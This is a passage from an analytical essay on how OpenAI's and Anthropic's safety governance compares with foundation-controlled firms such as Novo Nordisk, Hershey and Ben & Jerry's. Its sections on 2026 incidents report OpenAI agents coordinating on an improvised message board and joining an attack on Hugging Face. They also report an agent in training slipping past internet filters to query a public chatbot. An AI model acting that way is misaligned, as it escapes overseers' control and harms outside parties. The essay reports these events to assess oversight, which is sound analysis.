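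That majority could also try to reduce the committee's powers. The memorandum requires advance notice to California's attorney general of any material change to those powers, but it doesn't require the attorney general's consent. If the Foundation completely abolished the committee's power to halt releases, that would contradict the memorandum's statement that the committee "will continue to have" this power, and the attorney general could take the matter to a San Francisco court.

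Employees and Microsoft might also resist, but delaying a model would threaten the value of their shares far less than losing the chief executive did in 2023. The committee's narrow power may therefore be easier to use than the old board's broad power.

OpenAI's own rules are weaker than this example assumes. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not updated the *Preparedness Framework* since April 2025, so the framework didn't mention the committee's power to halt a release. It also set no specific safeguards for models at its highest danger level, Critical. OpenAI had meant to add them before any model reached that level, but in August 2026 it announced that its Astra model might already have done so in cyberattack capability. The coalition also objects to a narrower framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California and European law, and suspects that it will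 displace the stricter one. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

### Pressures that never reach the committee

The disagreement above starts with a release decision that the committee can see. In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Goldblatt argues that many of the most serious pressures on OpenAI produce no such decision. He writes that the structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". He lists commercial pressure that builds up without reaching a formal checkpoint, government demands that no private company can resist, and executives who act on their own.

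He also thinks OpenAI is using the PBC form backward. The law protects directors who give up some profit for a public purpose, because it was written for businesses that add one. Since OpenAI started with the mission and added the profit motive, its directors are protected when they give up some of the mission for profit. They are also protected from damages for carelessness in those decisions, and a goal as broad as benefiting humanity gives a court no standard for judging them. The safety rule partly answers his objection, because it doesn't let directors weigh profit against safety, but the objection still applies to pricing, hiring and the choice of customers.

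Goldblatt's test case is a confrontation between Anthropic and the Department of Defense in February 2026. Anthropic resisted the government's demands at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, which had more elaborate safeguards, did not visibly resist. He concludes that the leaders' conviction explains the difference, though he credits formal structures with making failures more visible and their consequences more serious. Two companies in one dispute can't establish that conviction was the cause, especially since nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

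The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better test of the triggers, because the important decisions came during testing, well before any release. Not For Private Gain has reconstructed the sequence. OpenAI's agents had been communicating on an improvised internal message board since May 12. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of cyberattack skills but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on July 7. Around 700 agents later took part in the attack, and OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

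The committee's authority extended this far, since the memorandum puts it in charge of overseeing safety practices in "model development and deployment". But it could only have intervened if someone had told it. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone did, and no sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had its own staff. Kolter receives what the business's board receives, and a judgment call by the people handling an incident may never reach that board. The condition about information fails here, because a trustee who hears only what managers pass upward can stop a release but may miss the decision that causes the harm.

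### Who stopped the training in 2026

OpenAI halted work on its most capable models twice in 2026. The first pause began in late July, after the attack on Hugging Face, and the company announced it on August 18. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company said it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28.

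Management appears to have made the decision. OpenAI's announcement uses "we" throughout and mentions neither the Foundation nor its committee. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the president, Greg Brockman, made the same announcement on social media. The new emergency procedure also relies on employees. When monitoring software raises its most serious kind of alert, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

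On September 20 an agent in training found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes the company's report: "We therefore stopped the affected training run". OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Micah Carroll, an OpenAI employee who leads a safety team, announced the halt. Again there was no mention of the Foundation. OpenAI later said the pause ended on October 1.

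On the public evidence, management ordered both pauses, though the committee may have pressed for either in private. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and the committee has final say over releases, including that of Astra in early September. But Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents by September 10, according to CNMO科技 (2026), a Chinese technology site.

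Management deserves part of the credit for that. The first pause delayed OpenAI's research, and the monitoring that came with it adds roughly 20% to the computing used by what it monitors. But executives also had their own reasons to stop. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. This resembles the restraint by conscience and public opinion that Berle hoped for in the 1950s more than it resembles control by a trustee.

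A trustee would be tested when managers wanted to restart and the trustee did not. OpenAI told Condon's news agency in September that it would resume "only when we are confident" that additional safeguards were in place. The conditions in its technical report were closing the gap and doing more testing, and they did not include the committee's approval.

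## Control by a purpose trust: Anthropic

The five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can together elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. None of the trustees is a director, so they can dismiss a director who neglects the mission without voting on their own jobs. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors can't do that. But the trustees don't manage the company themselves, and Anthropic's founders control most of the other votes.

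### The design of 2023

In 2021, its first year, Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its funding round. The committee wasn't due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to test the legal structure and look for suitable people. By the time Anthropic announced the details in 2023, the committee had become a trust.

Because the directors of a public benefit corporation still answer only to stockholders, Anthropic created the Trust as what it called "a different kind of stockholder", which would use its votes for the mission. Anthropic didn't expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary business, where it thought profit and public benefit were mostly compatible. It had extreme events in mind, such as the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe.

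Morley, Berger and Simmerman give the fullest account of the mechanics in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They helped design the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they are a good authority on its terms but not on its merits. Anthropic issued the Trust special Class T shares, which gave the Trust the right to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Each increase depended on time passing or on Anthropic raising a certain amount of money. Anthropic said the Trust would elect a majority within four years. It chose a gradual increase because it wanted a chance to correct mistakes along the way and thought a young company works better with fewer people to consult.

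The trustees' legal purpose is the same as the company's. They must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances interests as a public benefit corporation should, so a trustee can't simply vote for whatever is safest. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, though they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Each trustee serves a one-year term. Morley and colleagues present the short term as a form of accountability, because it makes trustees reevaluate one another often. A trustee who keeps disagreeing with the others also needs their votes every year to stay.

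The trustees have a broad right to ask the company for information and resources. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential data or avoid an expense far out of proportion to the benefit. On paper this is better than what OpenAI's directors had in 2023, but trustees still have to know enough to ask for the right information.

Anthropic must also warn the Trust before it takes certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who studied the company's charter, lists transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares among these steps. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes a Trust that can block important decisions, but the lawyers' account mentions only notice. Trustees who object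 to a plan have to use the time before it goes through to persuade the directors or replace them.

The design also included three ways to change the Trust's powers.

| Who has to agree | When they can do it |
|---|---|
| The trustees and the stockholders | At any time |
| The trustees and the company's directors | Only until the Trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board |
| A supermajority of stockholders, without the trustees | At any time, but the required supermajority grows as the Trust gains power |

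The time limit on the second route makes sense, since trustees who choose most of the board could otherwise rewrite the rules with their own appointees. The third route is more controversial. Morley and colleagues call it a "failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees. Anthropic defended it by saying that the Trust was an experiment and that people rarely get such things right on the first try. That concern is reasonable, because the Trust is untested and answers to almost nobody. But the third route also lets investors, if enough of them dislike what the trustees do for the public, take away the trustees' power to do it.

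### How the seats were filled

The Trust was slow to use its power. Its first director was Jay Kreps, a software executive who joined the board in 2024. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, in early 2026. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. His appointment gave the Trust's directors a majority for the first time, with four seats on a board that had grown to seven.

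The majority arrived a year before Anthropic's outer limit of four years, which ran until May 2027, but it may still have been late. The charter also set an earlier trigger, eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. Anthropic had raised more than twice that amount by November 2024. If the board had made its finding by then, the Trust could have chosen a majority by the summer of 2025, but it did not do so until the following spring. The board controlled when the eight months began, and the trustees were responsible for any later delay.

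The majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops reports that the Trust had still not replaced him on October 7. The board then looked like this:

| Director | Who elected them |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Holders of common stock |
| Daniela Amodei, president and chair of the board | Holders of common stock |
| Yasmin Razavi | Holders of preferred stock, meaning outside investors |
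| Reed Hastings | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | The Trust (loops infers this by elimination, because the announcement didn't say) |
| Vas Narasimhan | The Trust |
| Vacant since May | The Trust |

For at least four months in 2026, the trust had chosen only half of the directors in office, although it had the right to choose most of the board. Both of the company managers' seats were filled during that time.

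The Trust has also had trouble filling its own seats. Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained in October 2026. Another of the five, Paul Christiano, has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a later appointee, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). That left three trustees out of five until Stubbs joined on October 21. If the trustees decide by majority, two people could have picked most of the board of a company preparing for one of the largest share offerings in history. One seat was still empty when Lichtenberg examined the prospectus five days after Stubbs joined.

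### Five kinds of shares

Until the autumn of 2026, the Trust was Anthropic's only unusual stockholder. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that, before going public, the company asked its shareholders to create a second by approving a special class of stock for its founders. Anthropic's prospectus describes the resulting structure, which has five classes of common stock.

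| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Trust (one share) | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |
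| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | General matters, including the election of the other directors, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| E | Employees other than those founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Trust doesn't control three of the board seats. In 2023 Anthropic gave one of them to its newer investors, so that they would always be represented on the board. The founders' Class F share now outvotes all other holders in the elections for that seat and the two that the Amodeis hold, so the Trust and the founders together elect every director.

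Seven people own the company that holds the Class F share: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that they decide by majority, so any four of them control the share's 50.1% of the vote. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which make up the other 49.9%. Ordinary shareholders can therefore decide a vote only when the founders have no majority. For example, if the founders are deadlocked and 60% of Class A votes favor a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes also go in favor, and the proposal passes with 60% of the total.

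The founders' voting power depends little on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg reports that they hold about 240 million Class A shares each, and that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so the seven founders together own about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and could give away up to 98% and still keep a say in the Class F vote. These gifts would reduce their personal interest in Anthropic's profits without reducing their power.

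Some decisions need the approval of both the Trust's directors and the founders. If someone wanted Anthropic to give up its PBC status, the Trust's four directors could refuse to propose the change, and the founders could vote it down. The same goes for a merger. This protects the mission much better than the PBC form does by itself, but it works only against changes, so it doesn't help when both sides are content to carry on with a risky plan.

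The Class T share never expires, but the Class F share lapses once the company has gone 90 days with fewer than three of its seven founders still there. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer would have to win at least two annual elections to replace most of the board, if it could win those seats at all. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until the Class F share lapses, and the Trust to run it after that.

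Anthropic also planned for the loss of the Class T share. If the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. This safeguard is modest because those provisions leave so much to the directors' judgment.

Although the Trust was meant to make Anthropic's board more independent of management, its power also allowed a manager onto a committee that usually excludes them. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors choose board candidates, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust, and it used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee. The safety and risk committee is more reassuring on independence, since its members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the Trust.

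Amazon's and Google's Class N shares carry no votes, but a company can depend on an investor without giving it a vote, as OpenAI did on Microsoft. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock alongside the public offering, and that Anthropic can still ask it for another $10 billion if certain conditions are met. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for it and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock.

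Anthropic has more cash than OpenAI had in 2023. Mowshowitz puts its holdings before the offering at $131 billion, and Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than three times the two sums combined. A board could afford to hold back a model for a few months, but not for years unless it found someone else to pay those bills, and suppliers would then have considerable influence over the terms.

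### Who can overrule the Trust?

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, argued that the Trust might be powerless because Anthropic had said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without its consent. Anthropic hadn't published the trust agreement, so outsiders didn't know how large the supermajority had to be or whose shares counted toward it. If a few big investors could reach the threshold together, the trustees would have power only while those investors approved of how they used it. Stein-Perlman wanted the company to publish the agreement.

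He didn't show, or claim to show, that the Trust was powerless. The threshold might have been too high for any realistic group to reach. But a company that asks the public to trust a safeguard should be the one to show that it works, and Anthropic had withheld the documents that would have settled the question.

The sources from before the offering disagree about where the stockholders' override was. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the charter, the trust agreement and the related contracts all used the same rules for amendments, including the supermajority. When loops read the charter as amended in September 2026, he found no such rule. Anthropic could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. He presumed that the override was in the trust agreement, which was still private, as was a separate voting agreement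 that he thought might restrict whom the Trust could appoint. He hoped the share offering would make both documents public. It remains uncertain whether it did and whether the override survived.

The founders' new share makes a large difference to the override if it still exists. Suppose it counts general votes and requires a share *q* of them. Outside investors can't reach any threshold above 49.9% by themselves, so they can no longer remove the Trust's powers against the founders' wishes. The founders, who start with 50.1%, need a fraction

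(*q* − 0.501) / 0.499

of the remaining votes. For a two-thirds threshold that comes to about 33%, for three-quarters it is 50%, and for 85% it is 70%. Their own Class A shares would count toward these figures. Stein-Perlman worried mainly that investors would overrule the Trust for the sake of profit. Since the offering, the founders are better placed to do it, and investors would be their junior partners.

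Employees are another possible partner. Under the new structure, a board committee can put some of the Trust's choices to a vote of the employees, who hold the Class E shares. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the employees' votes more narrowly, as covering specified protections.

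The case for involving employees is that they know the technology better than most trustees, would see the effects of a bad appointment early, and in many cases joined Anthropic because of its mission. But the formal vote Anthropic has given them also lets them resist trustees who are supposed to be independent of them. OpenAI's employees had no such vote in 2023 and could only threaten to leave. A vote is more orderly than a mass resignation and may make one less likely.

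Because of changes since 2024, part of Stein-Perlman's criticism no longer applies. The Trust eventually appointed a majority of the board, and outside investors lost the power to outvote everyone else. Neither change shows that the trustees could win a dispute with the founders, and the Class F share made winning one harder.

### A contested release

Suppose Anthropic's testers find that a new model could help people attack power grids. The safety and risk committee wants to hold it back for six months. Dario Amodei believes the safeguards are good enough and wants to release it now.

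The trustees can't decide this themselves, because the prospectus expressly denies them authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to Popular AI. It's less clear who does decide. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement that the choice go to the board. In practice, then, managers can release a model unless the directors learn of the dispute and take it up. The directors have the power to do so, and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make its most consequential decisions.

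Assume the matter does reach the board, and that the three directors the founders elect all favor release except where the table shows otherwise.

| Situation | Votes to hold back | Votes to release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven seats filled, the Trust's four directors agree | 4 | 3 | Held back |
| All seven seats filled, one of the Trust's directors favors release | 3 | 4 | Released |
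| One Trust seat vacant, its three directors agree | 3 | 3 | The chief executive breaks the tie |
| One Trust seat vacant, but one of the founders' directors wants to wait | 4 | 2 | Held back |

With a full board, the Trust's directors can win a vote if they stay together. They may well split, and that wouldn't necessarily be a failure. Each has a duty to balance the interests involved, rather than act as the trustees' delegate, and could honestly decide that the benefits of release outweigh the risk.

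The third row matters most because it describes the board for much of 2026. The charter that loops examined let the chief executive break ties, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Owning shares wouldn't by itself give Amodei a conflict. So with one seat empty, the Trust would lose its majority, and Amodei would cast one of the three votes for release and then break the tie in his own favor.

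If the offering removed that rule, the result would depend on the wording of the motion. Under ordinary Delaware law, a motion needs a majority of the directors present, so three votes out of six aren't enough. A motion to stop the release would fail, and the managers could go ahead. But if the company's rules required the board to approve a release, a motion to approve it would also fail, and the managers would have to wait. Requiring the board's approval to release the most dangerous models would burden Anthropic very little, and it would protect the public when the directors are evenly split.

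The trustees could still respond by filling the empty seat with someone who shares the committee's concerns, or by replacing one of their directors who voted for release. They would first need to hear about the dispute, agree among themselves and find a candidate willing to join during it. The Trust went more than four months without replacing Kreps, while the company can release a model in a day. Removing a director over one vote would also look much like giving orders, which the trustees aren't supposed to do. They can use their power best well before a crisis, by choosing directors who will ask hard questions and accept delays.

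### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic did slow down after it went public. On November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The company had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

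Management appears to have decided on the delay. Amodei announced it as chief executive, and no published account describes the trustees as taking part in the decision. They had no authority to order such a delay. The board had that authority and may have discussed the plan or even asked for it, but the Amodeis also sit on the board. The trustees may also have given advice in private. Anthropic describes the Trust as advising the board and the company's leaders on the benefits and risks of AI, as well as selecting directors.

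The delay was a mild surprise, because a month earlier Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as ruling out most steps of this kind unless the whole industry took them together. Outsiders cannot easily judge the delay's cost to Anthropic, and its effect on safety may be small. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days.

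Anthropic's structure probably made the decision easier, since impatient shareholders couldn't vote Amodei out over it. But Mark Zuckerberg could delay a model at Meta just as safely without a trust. The Trust adds the possibility of a delay that the founders don't want. If the security work is unfinished in January and Amodei decides to start training anyway, the Trust's directors can stop him only if all four seats are filled and all four agree, or if one of the founders' directors sides with them.

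## Foundations and trusts that control companies outside AI

Anthropic's Trust dates from 2023 and OpenAI's present structure from 2025, so neither has much of a record, but nonprofits in northern Europe have controlled large companies for generations. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, has controlled the Danish brewer for 146 years (Schröder and Thomsen, *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, 2025). Companies like this have generally done well commercially, but there is much less evidence that their controllers put the public ahead of the company.

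### How industrial foundations work

An industrial foundation, also called an enterprise foundation, is a nonprofit that controls a business, usually because the founder gave it the shares. An article for the Carlsberg Foundation explains that the founder's heirs can't inherit the shares or divide them up. The foundation's board must pursue the purposes in its charter, which often combine the company's long-term development with grants for public causes. Some foundations support the founder's descendants instead. Board members normally choose their own successors.

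At Bosch, the German engineering group, votes and profits go to different organizations. Fried and Reiter report that a charitable foundation holds about 94% of the equity but has no control rights, while a separate trust has 93% of the votes. Anthropic's Class T share also separates votes from profits, but Bosch has no outside investors who could object to the arrangement.

*The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, by Eldar and Ørberg, gives two reasons why a nonprofit might control one business instead of owning a spread of investments. Some nonprofits, including the foundations behind Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg and the trust that controls Hershey, want a steady income for their charitable work. Others want the business itself to serve a social purpose, as OpenAI's nonprofit did when it put the mission before profit. Both reasons apply at the clothing company Patagonia,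 where one nonprofit spends the profits on environmental causes and a purpose trust uses its votes to keep production sustainable.

A foundation that depends on dividends for its income has roughly the same interests as other shareholders. Its success can show that people with no personal stake can supervise a profitable company, but it provides little evidence about whether they would give up profit to protect people outside the company. Eldar and Ørberg think OpenAI's 2025 restructuring moved it toward the income model, partly because it gave the Foundation a stake in the business.

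Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, instead argue that purpose helps businesses under nonprofit control succeed, in industries from AI to beer brewing. They draw on behavioral economics and research on organizations. Eldar and Ørberg reply that the income-seeking businesses in this group maximize their cash flow just as their competitors do. Schröder and Thomsen did find that foundation-owned companies are more likely to state a purpose beyond profit, but any company can easily publish such a statement.

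### Survival, profit and patience

*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) examined the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones did slightly better than the rest. Economists had reasons to expect foundations to be poor owners, because their board members don't profit from the company's success and nobody can take the company over if it performs badly.

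Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, followed 394 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other companies. Schröder and Thomsen studied listed companies around the world from 2001 to 2020, comparing 97 controlled by foundations with family-owned and investor-owned ones of similar size in the same industries.

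| Measure | Foundation-owned | Others | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving past age 40 | 30% | 10% | Thomsen and colleagues |
| Companies alive at 30 that were still alive at 60 | 70% | 20% | Thomsen and colleagues |
| Equity as a share of assets (higher means less debt) | 52% | 42% | Thomsen and colleagues |
| Index of long-term behavior, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 | Thomsen and colleagues |
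| Yearly return on assets | 12.1% | 10.0% | Schröder and Thomsen |
| Market value relative to assets (Tobin's q) | 1.63 | 1.32 | Schröder and Thomsen |

The survival figures partly reflect when foundations receive their companies, which is typically about 30 years after the founder started them. A company that fails at age 10 therefore counts as a failure of ordinary ownership, even if its founder had planned to give it to a foundation, and hardly any foundation-owned company can fail that young.

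Counting only from age 30 removes this distortion and still leaves a large gap. It doesn't correct for founders being more likely to hand over a thriving company than a struggling one. The study also counts a company that disappears in a merger as not surviving, so a foundation that refuses every offer improves its score even when a sale would have been better for everyone.

Foundation-owned companies scored only slightly higher than the others on the index of long-term behavior, which combines measures of investment, employment and financing. Most of the difference came from financing and seems largely to reflect lower borrowing. Among large companies, the foundation-owned ones scored lower on investment.

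Schröder and Thomsen argue that selection is unlikely to explain the higher profits, because the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average and few founders can see that far ahead. But Eldar and Ørberg mention that the Wellcome Trust sold its drug company because of strong competition. A sample of companies that foundations still control leaves out cases like that, which makes foundation ownership look better than it is.

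The 2008 financial crisis is a somewhat better test, because it hit companies whose ownership was already settled. Foundation-owned companies held their market value better, with a relative gain of 0.38 in Tobin's q. They also seem to have cut fewer jobs, though that result is statistically weak.

Selection probably explains a good part of the survival gap and an unknown part of the extra profit. The studies give better support to the modest conclusion that control by people with no personal stake doesn't usually ruin a company. Schröder and Thomsen claim little more than this themselves. (Several industrial foundations, including those behind Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, helped to fund their work.)

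Some evidence suggests that foundation ownership benefits people other than shareholders. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study of 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies scored about 8 points higher than other companies on environmental, social and governance ratings. Such ratings tend to depend on policies and disclosure as well as results, so they are only a rough guide to how a company treats outsiders.

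Foundations can also be tough on managers. Thomsen and colleagues found that in ordinary years, foundation-owned companies had about 7 fewer senior manager departures per 100 companies than comparable companies did. After a year of losses, the foundation-owned companies had about 2 more.

Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies perform better when the foundation's board keeps its distance from managers. They suggest that this distance turns board members into "virtual owners", who see information and decisions much as outside investors would. Anthropic's trustees are more distant from managers than most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors are. But the study measures economic performance, and distance can make it easier for managers to withhold bad news about safety.

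### Novo Nordisk's new board

In October 2025 Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has about 28% of the shares but 77% of the votes, had wanted much bigger changes to the board than Lund and his colleagues would accept. In November it used its votes to make its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, chair of the company. Sørensen had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive until 2016.

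The Foundation acted for commercial reasons, and the two sides weren't arguing about the price of insulin or who could afford Wegovy. Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, its share price had fallen by more than half since mid-2024, and Sørensen thought the board had reacted too slowly to changes in the American market.

That fits the purposes Fried and Reiter list for the Foundation. The first is to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research. The others, which all need dividends, are to support medical research, diabetes care in Danish research hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. The Foundation was serving the public only indirectly, by protecting the income that pays for its grants.

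The episode shows that a foundation can replace a board and make the change last, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit couldn't make its removal of the chief executive last in 2023. But employees and other investors have less reason to resist an owner who wants the company to earn more. Telling Novo Nordisk to sell Wegovy for less than the most profitable price would be a harder test for the Foundation. Sørensen also chairs both the Foundation and the company, which removes much of the distance between them that Hansmann and Thomsen found useful.

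### Hershey's trustees and the attorney general

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, gave control of his company to a trust that supports a school for children in need. The trustees choose their own successors and can elect every director of The Hershey Company. According to Fried and Reiter, the trustees' sole duty is to keep money flowing to the trust and the children it supports.

In July 2002 news broke that the trustees planned to sell the company. More than half of the trust's wealth was in Hershey shares, and spreading it across many investments would have made the school's income safer. People in Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared that a buyer would close factories. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a local court to stop the sale on the grounds that it would harm the community. The court issued an injunction in early September. Two weeks later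 the trustees turned down a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley, the chewing gum company, and abandoned the sale.

Enforcement worked quickly here. The attorney general had clear authority over charitable trusts, the sale took weeks to arrange, and the people it threatened were voters who knew about it.

It is harder to say whether enforcement worked well. The trustees owed their duty to the school, while the attorney general was defending the town. The share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale and fell back to $65 when the trustees abandoned it. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later studied these price changes and estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. By their estimate the school lost money too, since its trust was the largest shareholder.

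Even if a neutral controller should weigh a factory town's claims, as a supporter of Berle could argue, the trustees had no clear duty to do so, and a candidate for governor was a poor judge of how much those claims should count. Pennsylvania's legislature created part of that duty later that year, when it told charitable trustees to consider a major local employer's importance to its community.

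### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

When Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an unusual division of power, which Fried and Reiter describe. Unilever controlled Ben & Jerry's finances and operations and appointed its chief executive, while an independent board had primary responsibility for its social mission and the integrity of its brand. Nine of the board's eleven members elected one another and their successors, and Unilever couldn't remove them.

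For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private. In 2008, for instance, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says it objected because the closure would damage the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open.

The conflict became public in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the West Bank and East Jerusalem and wouldn't renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The independent directors had pushed for this over Unilever's objections. The chief executive then added a sentence saying the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the directors told NBC this wasn't their position. Several American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and the licensee sued. Unilever settled in June 2022 by giving the licensee permanent rights to the business, including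 in the places where the directors had wanted sales to end.

Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever, reached a settlement in December 2022 and sued again in November 2024, claiming that Unilever had blocked its public statements and donations. Unilever denied the claims. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit on the board's independent directors. The limit forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees on the board.

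Magnum said it would appoint a new independent chair, who would then choose the other independent directors. In early 2026 the former directors asked the court to let them challenge the new rules. The lawsuit was still open in May, when Fried and Reiter published their account.

Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors harmed Unilever's investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted, and they see a similar risk at OpenAI. They are convincing about the directors' aims. The harm to investors is harder to measure, because Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value at a time when it had also reported disappointing results. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

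They also argue that the directors went beyond their mission, which had centered on issues like sustainability and farming and was called "nonpartisan" in the charter. But the charter also included eliminating injustices in "international communities", and the merger agreement allowed the company's objectives to evolve. OpenAI's mission leaves even more room for such arguments.

The directors lost mainly because they lacked the money and staff to carry out their mission. They had the right to block uses of the brand that they reasonably judged damaging. But they depended on a chief executive chosen by Unilever for anything that required action, even posting a statement on the company's website. Once the owner stopped cooperating, they could do little except sue.

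### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about which posts to remove. In 2019 it set up a Delaware purpose trust, the legal form that Anthropic later used, to pay for the Board through a separate company. Meta initially put in $130 million and promised another $150 million in 2022. The Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) bars Meta from revoking the trust. The trustees may remove a Board member for misconduct but not for an unwelcome decision.

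Meta's Oversight Board can decide whether a particular post stays up, and the trust deed states that Meta intends to follow those decisions. The Board can only give advice on general policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board complained in April that Meta had announced the changes hastily, but it couldn't reverse them.

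Meta also keeps some influence over the trust. The trustees need its consent to amend the terms. Meta can't simply take back what it has given, but neither it nor anyone else has to contribute more money, except in two specified cases.

The Oversight Board has probably avoided the fate of Ben & Jerry's directors because restoring or deleting a single post costs Meta almost nothing. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee also has a narrow subject, but each release it halts could cost the company a great deal of money, so OpenAI has a much stronger reason to resist.

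### The five conditions and the limits of the comparison

The table applies the five conditions to the people who held the trustee's role in each case.

| Condition | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Hershey Trust in 2002 | Ben & Jerry's independent directors | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
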